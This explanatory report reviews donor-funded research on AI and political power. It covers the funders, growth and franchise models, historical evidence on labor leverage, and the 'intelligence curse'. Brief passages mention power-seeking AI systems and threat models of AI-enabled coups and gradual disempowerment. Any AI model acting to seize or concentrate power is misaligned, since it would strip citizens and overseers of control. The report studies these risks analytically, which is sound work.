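# Donor-funded research on AI and political power since 2023

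## What is meant by the political economy of AI power, and who are the donors?

The political economy of AI power is the study of who would hold wealth and political power in a society where AI does much of the work. A few scholars wrote about it before 2023. Since about 2024, a small group of donors whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI has funded research on it. These donors had previously funded mostly technical safety research, AI policy and forecasts of economic growth.

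Four ideas recur in the newer research. Labor leverage is the power citizens have over rulers and employers who need their work, military service and cooperation. Researchers worry that automation would take it away. The intelligence curse, a term used by the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is the claim that states and firms that earn from AI rather than from people will lose the incentive to invest in people. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without a single takeover. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group, using AI to do what used to require many people's cooperation.

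Have the funders turned toward political economy, or have they only added a few peripheral grants to an older program? Which disciplines does the work use? These questions need separate answers because a donor can take up the subject of power and still hire only computer scientists, philosophers and growth economists.

### One question, three disciplines

Political economy is the study of how economic resources and political power shape each other. Economists, political scientists and sociologists all practice it, in quite different ways. One old puzzle is why a government of the well-off would give the vote to people poorer than themselves, as British governments did for many working men in 1867 and 1884.

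An economist would start with a game-theoretic model. In the best-known one, published by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in 2000, a rich elite holds power and a poor majority can now and then threaten revolution, such as during a slump. The elite could try to prevent a revolt by redistributing income, but the poor know this threat is temporary, so they have no reason to believe the payments will continue after it passes. Extending the vote solves this problem because it gives future decisions about taxes to the people who gain from redistribution. If the model is right, extensions of the vote should tend to follow unrest, and the economist would look for that pattern in data from many countries.

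A political scientist would ask who voted for the bill and what they hoped to gain. Dawn Teele's *Forging the Franchise* (2018) explains the timing of votes for women largely by party competition. Politicians came to support reform when they were insecure in office and thought they could win the new voters, and when a suffrage movement was strong enough to bring those voters out. The evidence comes from party strategy, legislative votes and close comparison of a few countries.

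A sociologist would first ask how the excluded became a group that could make demands. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens traced democracy to changes in the balance of power between classes. Industry brought workers together in towns and factories, where they could form unions and parties, and it weakened the large landowners, who had the most to lose if more people could vote.

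These accounts could all be partly true of the same reform, but they lead to different research on AI. Someone working from the game would ask whether the threat of revolt survives when machines both do the work and guard the rulers. A student of parties would look for politicians who stand to gain by protecting displaced workers. Someone working from the class account would worry that people who no longer meet at work may find it hard to organize at all, whatever their grievances, a problem mostly left out of the game.

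### Transformative AI and growth modeling

The donors brought their own vocabulary to the subject, and its central term is transformative AI. The definition goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) applied the term to AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

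Under a more detailed version, AI would qualify if it could do the whole job of human scientists in developing a technology of that importance. It would also qualify if it could perform, at about the cost of human employees, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would qualify if they became advanced enough to drive such a transition themselves.

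Usage has been loose since then. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* criticizes this looseness, noting that some people use the term for changes on the scale of electricity and others for something as drastic as the industrial revolution. The clause about jobs matters most for questions of political power, so the useful definition is AI that can do most of the work people now do, with effects comparable to the industrial revolution or larger.

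Growth modeling is the use of economists' models of output, capital and ideas to forecast what AI would do to economic growth. A simple model has the form

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A the stock of technology and ideas, K capital, L labor, and α a number between 0 and 1. Researchers, who are part of L, produce the ideas that raise A. In ordinary times labor is the bottleneck. A richer economy can build more machines, but it does not thereby get more people, and growth stays moderate. Now let AI substitute for labor, research labor included. Output then buys more AI workers, who produce more ideas and more output, which buys more AI workers again. If the feedback is strong enough, and new ideas do not become hard to find too quickly, growth accelerates. Tom Davidson worked through models of this family for Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*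 (2021), where "explosive" meant growth in world output of at least 30 percent a year.

The equation implies that in competitive markets labor earns the share 1−α of income, and once AI workers vastly outnumber people, nearly all of that share goes to whoever owns the AI. The model does not cover who the owners are or whether anyone else can make them share, so political economy would have to address those questions. An economy ten times as large could bring broad prosperity, or a single family could own everything.

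### The donors

Coefficient Giving is the largest of the funders. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy, and took its present name in November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, according to an interview with Tuna in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*; Coefficient does the research and recommends the grants.

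Other donors are slowly catching up. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put their share at over $200 million of a total that passed $1 billion that year. Only some of this money is for AI. The Next Web reported that roughly half of the $2 billion expected for 2026 is a one-off allocation to global health charities.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. It has an estimated $20 million to $40 million to distribute across all its rounds in 2026, some of which is for climate change and animal welfare.

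The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and makes grants, and is best known for its March 2023 open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause. Elon Musk was the majority funder of its early three-year grant program, according to Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated a very large amount of cryptocurrency to the institute.

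Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy people who want to influence the long-term future, and it investigates grants on their behalf. It also runs its own pooled funds, including one for frontier AI.

These four donors are connected. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy co-funded the institute's first call for proposals, and Coefficient Giving (2025) lists Longview among the advisers it supported early on. When several of them start to fund the same kind of research at about the same time, their decisions may come from discussions among people who know each other, so their agreement deserves less weight than independent conclusions would.

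### How a grant comes about

Some grants start with a request for proposals, in which a funder publicly states what it wants to pay for. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance asked applicants to spend no more than an hour on a short expression of interest. Staff judged these mainly on whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, on the applicant's record, and on strategic judgment. The promising ones went on to a full application. The money could come from Good Ventures or any of more than twenty other donors. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year.

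In other cases the funder initiates the grant. A grantmaker hears of a person or project, investigates, and invites an application, or finds a founder for an organization that does not exist yet. Longview's *Grantmaking* describes a version of this process with two rounds of investigation, after which at least two staff members must consider the opportunity exceptional. The donor then receives a written report with numerical predictions and the strongest case against the grant.

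Tallinn relies on panels of recommenders to propose grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An applicant normally needs a quick "speculation grant" first, from someone whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers have chosen. The recommenders then estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and software combines their estimates into proposed allocations. In 2026, the main track had six recommenders, and the smaller Freedom and Fairness tracks had three each. The recommenders change from round to round, so a shift in the results can reflect the new panel as much as a change in what Tallinn wants.

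Funders' priorities are easier to trace when grants are awarded through public calls, which state those priorities in writing. The record of an invited grant often contains little more than a name and a sum, so a funder's interests can shift for some time before any call reflects the change.

Coefficient first chooses its causes by comparing their importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little money others already give). Neglectedness counts against established political subjects. When Smith raised the criticism that Coefficient was not investing in American democracy, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that it did spend on the United States. One reason it did not spend more, he said, was that the cause is "not as neglected." Such a funder may therefore find research on AI and power attractive but not research on democracy, even if the two overlap a good deal.

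### What the donors funded up to 2023, and who was already writing about power

Concern about power was present from the start, but it was minor. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a report of August 2015, mentioned that AI might become a "tool for social control." A year later Karnofsky divided the main dangers into accidents, where a system pursues a goal that nobody intended, and misuse, where "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions" obtain a powerful technology. Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, broadened misuse in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* to include a government or company that gains a strong lead in AI and uses it against the interests of most people.

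Karnofsky put job loss and inequality in a residual category and gave three reasons for caring less about them: they would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond; they seemed less extreme and less likely to be a global catastrophe; and others were already working on them. This judgment was explicitly tentative, but it is central to the later debate because the idea of gradual disempowerment directly contradicts the first two reasons. If people lose their economic importance, they may also lose the means to respond, and a slow process could then end in catastrophe.

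Funding followed the earlier view. A large part went to technical safety, and policy work grew alongside it. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to the cause by March 2019, half of it to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University institute that advises policymakers.

*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written in late 2020 by Luke Muehlhauser, a senior staff member, describes the program. Muehlhauser defined AI governance broadly enough to include politics and institutions, but his model of success, the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, was narrower. Foundations had paid experts to write a report on Soviet nuclear weapons, and the experts briefed two senators, who then wrote the law. In this model, influence comes through expertise, and movements, unions and voters play no part.

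He also explained that the funder held back from many political goals because it often could not tell whether achieving them, tighter regulation for instance, would make things better or worse. This uncertainty was a reason to fund research and training. For example, Open Philanthropy granted about $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for research and for bringing new people into the field.

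Even the word "power" usually referred to something other than political power. Joe Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2023), which Open Philanthropy listed among its key staff writings, is about AI systems that seek power themselves. Growth modeling, as in Davidson's report, covered the economic side.

In 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. One of its main sections, "AI politics," covers domestic politics, international political economy, and security. The risks it lists include labor displacement, inequality, a world market controlled by a few firms, and stronger totalitarian rule. The next year Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk, where the technology can cause harm by changing everyone's incentives, even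 if nobody makes a mistake or intends harm. Much of the later work is about structural risk.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, addressed distribution by proposing that a company promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they reached an extreme level, measured as a share of world output. Muehlhauser listed a 2020 work by O'Keefe and colleagues, probably this one, among the research he had found helpful. Its treatment of contracts and corporate law is careful, but the proposal has a political weakness, since a firm that earns a visible fraction of world output might also be strong enough to break its promise.

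Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote that report, came closest to the later research in a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?* He suggested that democracy may have spread because of economic conditions peculiar to the industrial age, and that automation could undo them by making ordinary people's labor worth little. Dafoe and Garfinkel both worked at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. Money from these donors was therefore reaching people who thought about AI and political power several years before the funders named the subject in their calls.

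## Why does work give citizens political leverage, and what would automation do to it?

Citizens can hurt their rulers by striking, refusing orders, deserting from the army or revolting. A ruler who expects such resistance will concede if giving people what they want would do less damage to the ruler's interests. Labor leverage is the part of this power that comes from work and military service. It operates largely as a threat, so it can shape policy for years without a large strike.

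Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers demand a benefit that would cost their ruler 20. Refusing would lead to a strike that would cost him 60, and breaking the movement by force would cost 30, so he grants the benefit. Now suppose AI can do most of the strikers' work and much of the policing, so that a strike would cost him 10 and repression 5. Repression is now his cheapest option, so he chooses it over paying the workers, even though they are as numerous and angry as before.

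Either change alone would have been enough to stop the ruler from conceding, since he would have waited out a less harmful strike, or used force if repression had become easier. He could also stop conceding well before AI can do all of the work. If the harm a strike does to him falls in proportion to the share of the work that AI can cover, he stops conceding once that share passes two-thirds.

### Why rulers grant votes as well as payments

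The illustration treats a concession as a single payment, but people usually want something that lasts. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) models when a threatened elite can prevent a revolution with temporary payments to the poor and when it has to give them the vote. In any year there is a probability q that the poor can mount a revolution, which would succeed but destroy part of the country's capital. The elite moves first and can do nothing, tax itself for that year, or extend the vote permanently, after which the poor majority sets the taxes.

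Let y be a poor person's yearly income without redistribution, g the most that taxation could add to it, and r the yearly income a poor person would have after a revolution. Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight people give to next year compared with this one. Having the vote is worth y + g a year. If the elite keeps power and pays only when it feels threatened, the poor get the equivalent of

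y + g − β(1 − q)g

a year, because the payments stop whenever the threat does. Temporary payments prevent a revolution only if this amount is at least r.

If y = 10, g = 5, r = 13 and β = 0.9 (again invented numbers), the vote is worth 15 to the poor and revolt is worth 13, so they do not revolt once they have the vote. If the threat of revolt arises in one year out of five, temporary payments are worth only 11.4, so the poor would rather revolt and the elite has to give them the vote. If the threat arises in four years out of five, the payments are worth 14.1 and the elite can keep power to itself. A well-organized working class may therefore be less likely to get the vote, because it can threaten revolt often enough to enforce the elite's promises itself. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, built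 a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it.

The two economists shared the 2024 economics prize with Simon Johnson. In its background paper for the prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes the general obstacle as a commitment problem, in which bad institutions persist because the parties cannot bind themselves to a better bargain.

In this model, automation would act mainly by lowering r. If machines guard the elite's property, a revolution becomes more destructive or less likely to succeed. Once r falls below 10, the poor have no reason to revolt and the elite gives them nothing. A fall in q, however, could help the poor. In the example, going from four threatening years in five to one in five would lead the elite to replace temporary payments with the vote. Workers who are losing their strength might therefore win permanent guarantees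 if they can still mount one serious threat.

The model in Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* does not include strikes, and the poor are dangerous in it because they can seize property. That makes it weak evidence that *work* gives people power, because the unemployed can seize property too. Acemoglu and Robinson expect the threat of revolution to be greatest when people have little to lose by it, as in a recession. Mass unemployment could therefore take away the strike while making revolt more attractive. The result would then depend on how easily the ruler could repress the revolt.

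*Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) analyzes an elite's choice between making concessions and using force. A tough elite loses nothing by repressing, a flexible one loses something, and a weak one cannot repress at all. When the poor know which kind they face, the tough elite concedes nothing, the flexible one makes a limited concession such as votes for the middle class, and the weak one grants full democracy. When they do not know, a limited concession can look like weakness and provoke the revolt it was meant to prevent, so an elite may prefer either force or full democracy. Automated policing would make weak and flexible elites tough. Repression is also more likely in a more unequal society, because democracy would cost the rich more there. If most income went to the owners of AI, democracy would cost the elite more at the same time as automation made repression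 easier.

### Workers need organization as well as jobs

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player, but the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi started from the difficulty of getting them to act together. In *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983), he defines power resources as whatever enables people to reward or punish others. Capital is easy to concentrate, so a few owners can use a great deal of it. Each worker has only his or her own capacity to work, which gives little power until many workers withhold it together, as unions and labor parties enable them to do.

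Korpi's theory also explains why strikes are a poor measure of labor's strength. Strikes became rare in Sweden after the Social Democrats established themselves in government in the 1930s, because workers could now win in parliament much of what they had previously fought for through strikes. Unions recruit at work and often supply labor parties with money and organizers, so automation could weaken workers in elections too.

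Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens found that the working class was the most consistent supporter of full democracy but was seldom strong enough to win it without allies, usually in the middle class or among small farmers. On this view, what happens to workers displaced by automation depends partly on whether people who still have economic power take their side.

Being economically necessary does not by itself give workers rights. Around 1900, Southern states in the US took the vote away from most Black men even though landowners there depended on Black labor. Violence, debt and discriminatory law made it very hard for Black workers to organize or withhold their labor. Slavery is an even clearer example. The argument about automation is therefore strongest for countries where workers are both necessary and free to organize.

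### What happened when people rioted, served and protested

The British Reform Act of 1832 offers unusually detailed evidence on the threat of revolt. From August 1830 to the spring of 1831, farm laborers rioted across the English countryside and smashed threshing machines that had taken much of their winter work. The general election of April to June 1831 was in effect a referendum on extending the vote, which the Whigs supported and nearly all Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these "Swing" riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the election results, allowing for how each constituency had voted previously.

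Each additional riot nearby raised the share of Whigs elected by 0.47 percentage points. The Whig share was 5.2 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots (at least 12) than in the quarter with the fewest (one at most). Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of the Whigs' overall gain, but the averages they report (42.9 percent before, 56.6 percent after, and 48.1 percent from the riots alone) imply about 38 percent. Other methods gave larger effects, including one that used travel time from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, to isolate differences in rioting that came from how the unrest spread along the roads. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before they peaked, so the affected places were probably not just more reformist to begin with.

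This is good evidence that fear of disorder changed how people voted, but the rioters gained little. The act increased the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, and the farm laborers were not among the new voters. Whigs and Tories had agreed to put down the laborers' riots by force, and the elite made concessions to a less frightening group that owned property.

The same economists found a more mixed picture inside Parliament. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the House of Commons vote of March 22, 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. Peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role, and some members voted for reform because their counties stood to gain seats. Violent urban unrest had some influence, but violent rural unrest had none. Fear may have worked mostly on voters who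 lived near the riots, since riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no detectable effect in the 1831 election. But Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

Conscription tests the idea of leverage more directly, because the state needs something that only its citizens can provide. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examines countries that had not yet given all men the vote. Its sample has 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions of the male franchise, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985. Without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 percent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent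 in wartime. The analysis controls for income, urbanization, land inequality and several other factors. The wartime figure is rough because the sample has so few extensions.

Governments may have given men the vote in exchange for risking their lives, or because they feared the armed men they had assembled. If fear were the reason, the effect should have been strongest just after a war, when the soldiers came home, and should have extended to other democratic reforms. Ingesson and colleagues found neither, so they favor the exchange explanation. Britain fits this account, since it introduced conscription during the First World War and gave all men the vote in 1918, toward the war's end.

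The Swing riots thus support the view that citizens have leverage because the state fears disorder, a fear that could survive mass unemployment. The conscription data support a different kind of leverage, in which the state makes concessions in exchange for its people's service. That exchange would end if automation meant the state no longer needed their service.

Political unrest in China appears to increase government purchases of technology used for repression. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with contracts in which local police and security agencies bought facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. To check that unrest was the cause, the paper also estimated the effect using only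 unrest attributed to local weather, and found a larger increase of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

They used the weather again to see whether the technology worked. Weather that usually favors protest led to fewer protests in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition for their police. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect. Agencies that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer police afterward and shifted toward skilled desk jobs.

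This resembles the fall in the cost of repression in the opening illustration, since the state got more control from fewer officers. But most of the unrest was local, and making local protests rarer is much easier than surviving a general strike or a mutiny. The counts also come from news reports in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not rest primarily on AI, at least so far.

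### The argument applied to AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most general version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because economies and states cannot run without human labor and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. As AI replaces people, unions lose leverage, and employers that many people would refuse to work for can easily find competent AI labor instead.

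Donors have adopted a version of this reasoning. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, observes that people trying to centralize power have historically needed help from employees, soldiers, judges and officials, who could object. Automating their jobs would remove that protection, and the danger is greatest in a coup. This leverage belongs to people in particular posts. A few thousand officers and officials may be able to stop an illegal order even if the wider public has no economic power, and a country could lose these objectors while most people still had jobs. Longview also asks for research on mass unemployment and labor's falling share of income, under the heading of political economy.

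In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this premise. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. People in those jobs could refuse to do them, so some leverage would survive. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such control would last, because AI labor may become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. A supervisor who approves whatever the system proposes would gain little leverage by refusing to work. The two sides disagree about how much judgment people would exercise in the remaining jobs, which neither can yet observe.

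Unions could lose bargaining power much earlier than either account requires. An employer only needs a substitute good enough to get through a strike, and even a believable plan to automate may make workers settle for less. Unions can also shrink for other reasons, as they have in the United States, where members fell from about 20 percent of employees in 1983 to about 10 percent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

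However, partial automation can strengthen the workers who remain. Shipping containers eliminated most of the work of loading cargo by hand, but the dockworkers who were left controlled a bottleneck. In October 2024, roughly 45,000 of them shut down ports along the American East and Gulf coasts for three days. They won large raises, and the contract they signed the next year limits automation until 2030. The larger worry still holds, because far fewer people have this leverage than once did, and the contract is temporary. The contract is therefore more like a temporary payment in Acemoglu and Robinson's model than like the vote.

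### Can people keep rights without leverage?

Retired people are a counterexample to the argument that citizens' political leverage comes from work. They cannot strike, yet they receive some of the largest public benefits in rich democracies. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traced much of older Americans' political activity to Social Security, the public pension program, which gave them income, free time and a common interest to defend. In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts to early-retirement benefits, and about a week later the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea.

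The opening illustration left out elections. Suppose the ruler would also lose his office, which he values at 50, if he refused the workers' demand. After automation, he would lose 60 by enduring the strike, 55 by repressing the workers, and still only 20 by conceding, so he would concede even though nobody's work is worth much to him. Elections can therefore fully replace labor leverage, as long as he cannot cancel or rig them.

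Nobody has observed a democracy in which almost everyone was economically unnecessary. Pensioners have political influence without working, but they are weaker evidence about a fully automated society than they first appear. They worked before they retired, and most voters have retired parents or expect to retire themselves. Governments also still need soldiers, judges and election officials to carry out their decisions.

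Rights have nevertheless outlasted some of the bargains that produced them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer needed to draft. By then parties had organized around these voters, courts protected them, and most people took universal suffrage for granted. Advocates of the labor-leverage argument have to explain why such protections would fail after automation when they survived the end of the mass army. Their best reply is probably that both countries still needed these men as workers and taxpayers.

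Newer rights have proved more fragile. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their main model that elites cannot take the vote back. They argue that excluding people is difficult once political parties have formed, though they acknowledge that coups happen. Part of that difficulty comes from people's ability to resist, which automation might reduce. The model explains why a vote is more credible than a promise in an economy that needs workers, but it does not establish that the vote would remain credible in an economy that doesn't.

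### How far has AI replaced workers?

So far, AI has replaced too few people to test any of this. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reports as its main finding that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, it has affected hiring first, and people who were never hired cannot strike. A lasting gap could also deprive unions and professions of new members while older colleagues kept their jobs.

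Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found smaller effects in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay and hours records. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent. Their data largely predate AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so the result is better evidence about chatbots than about the systems firms are using in 2026. An average across all workers in an occupation could also hide a decline that affects only the youngest.

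## Would governments that live off AI income neglect their people?

Citizens are useful to a government even when they pose no threat to it, because people with skills and jobs pay tax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dollar spent on schooling raises a pupil's total later wages by $3. A government that taxes wages at 40 percent gets $1.20 back, which is more than it spent. If automation cuts the wage gain to $0.50, the government gets back only $0.20, and a ruler who cares only about revenue stops paying for schools.

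In this illustration, the government stops funding schooling once each dollar spent raises wages by less than $2.50. At a gain of $2, schooling would still produce twice what it cost, but the government would recover only $0.80 for each dollar it spent. The pupil would keep the other $1.20, so families with savings might pay for school themselves. Poor families would probably go without, even though educating their children would still be a good investment for the country.

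Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend this reasoning to nearly everything that governments and companies do for ordinary people. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. Many of these countries are rentier states, which live mainly off income from their resources and depend little on taxing their citizens. Drago and Laine expect governments that live off AI to develop the same incentives, but stronger.

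### From entry-level jobs to the state budget

The series grew out of two posts. In December 2024 Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) He argued that AI able to replace labor would give society less reason to care about people and would entrench whoever already had capital, by which he meant factories and data centers as well as money. In January 2025 Drago named the problem and developed the comparison with oil. The April series reworked both posts and added a set of remedies and an account of how automation would spread through firms.

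Drago and Laine's account of firms starts with a company that can have an AI system do a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the analyst costs. They expect most companies to hire fewer graduates at first, without firing anyone, and to lay people off later, during a recession or after a bad quarter. Each better generation of AI then replaces the next level of the hierarchy, until only the top executives remain. A few firms might replace even the executives, though Drago and Laine call this their most speculative step. The employment gap among young Americans in exposed occupations fits the first stage, but it is weak evidence that the later stages will follow.

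Automation would also change what money can buy. Investors today need talented people, who are rare, hard to recognize and often care more about their work than their salary. A capable AI system can be copied, so anyone rich enough could buy first-rate work in any field. A venture capital fund, for instance, might start hundreds of AI-run companies without having to find founders. People who start with nothing would lose their main way to move up, and fortunes made before automation could last for generations.

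The state budget would change last. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect that share to climb toward what some governments get from oil or mining, which by their figures is about 30 percent in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A government in that position gains more from a new power station than from a new school. Companies would also lose interest in ordinary people, because customers without wages buy little and companies could trade mostly with each other and with the rich.

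Norway is on that list, yet Norwegians are among the best-served citizens anywhere. A government that loses one reason to spend on people will neglect them only if it has no other reason, and governments have had several. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that most of the expansion of state primary schooling came before democracy, and she argues that rulers often built schools after internal conflict to make people obedient. Such a ruler might keep the schools open after automation to teach obedience. Public services would also be easier to afford. If AI multiplied a government's revenue by ten, schools that now take a tenth of the budget would take a hundredth.

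### What oil money did to governments

Most of the evidence on governments that can do without their people's taxes comes from oil exporters. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted how democratic it was five years later. The study used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and allowed for income, earlier level of democracy and several other factors. Oil exporters were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. For a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, the difference was about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

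Ross found some support for three explanations. The first is that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, the second is that it pays for soldiers and police, and the third is that it brings wealth without moving people into the industrial and office jobs where demands for democracy tend to grow. Only the third resembles neglect. Under the first, rulers spend heavily on their people to keep them quiet.

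Comparing countries in this way has a serious weakness. Oil makes up a large share of an economy when the rest of the economy is small, and bad government may have kept it small. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They followed each country over time, in many cases from before it produced any oil, and compared oil producers with similar countries that had none. They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian, and many of their tests suggested a slight effect in the opposite direction.

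Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the pair's own data. They pointed out that foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry and prices soared, so the money began to reach rulers. When they let the effect of oil differ before and after this change, they found that from about 1980 oil-rich autocracies were less likely to become democratic. The dividing line is convincing because it marks a known transfer of income, although it leaves less than three decades of data for the later period.

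This dispute does not come up in the discussion under the forum announcement of *The Intelligence Curse*. One commenter there rejected the standard account of the resource curse, arguing that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to be a useful comparison. Its authors replied with quotations from Terry Lynn Karl's 1997 book on oil states, a 1997 article by Miguel Centeno on war and taxation in Latin America, and Frederick Cooper's 2002 history of Africa, and noted that Karl's argument had nearly 5,000 citations. These works support the idea that a state's source of income shapes its institutions, but they were published well before Haber and Menaldo's challenge, so quoting them does not answer it.

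All three statistical studies measure democracy, but the intelligence curse is mainly a claim about neglect, and oil states differ enormously in how much they neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor while the president's circle kept the money.

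Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers built welfare states to survive a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but don't find it very reassuring. They argue that a ruler who funds welfare out of fear can go back to repression, that AI would help him spot threats early, and that armed drones could make an uprising hopeless.

The small Gulf monarchies come closer than any other countries to not needing their citizens' work. Foreigners do most of the private-sector jobs, and in Qatar citizens are little more than a tenth of the population. Yet Qataris get free schooling, health care and well-paid government jobs, partly because a few hundred thousand citizens share one of the world's largest gas fields. They have almost no say in how the country is run. The migrants, whose work the country does need, get far less and cannot vote.

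Norway is the example most people would like to copy. When it found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years and had competent, mostly honest officials. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is good news for rich democracies that build AI. But by Drago and Laine's figure, Norway gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, much of it from people's wages and spending, so nobody knows whether its institutions would have survived if it had needed no workers.

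The oil evidence therefore supports a narrower fear than the one in the essays. Income that does not come from the people tends to keep autocrats in power, but it has produced lavish welfare in some countries and misery in others.

### How AI income differs from oil income

AI income, like oil income, needs few workers. AI could take this much further, because even an oil state employs soldiers, police and clerks, and AI and robots might do those jobs. Because oil also runs out or loses its value, Saudi Arabia has been trying to build other industries, and has loosened some restrictions on women along the way. Drago and Laine think a government living off AI would face no such pressure.

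The analogy between AI and oil is weaker on competition. An oil field with low production costs yields a large profit year after year because rivals cannot make another one. An AI company's rivals can train a similar model or give one away, and the company may have to spend most of what it earns on its next model to keep its customers. If prices fall close to cost, much of the gain goes to users and to the owners of scarcer things such as chips, electricity and land. AI companies would then be less like oil producers. But this would not help people who have lost their jobs and own none of those scarce things, so the basic worry remains even if AI companies make little profit.

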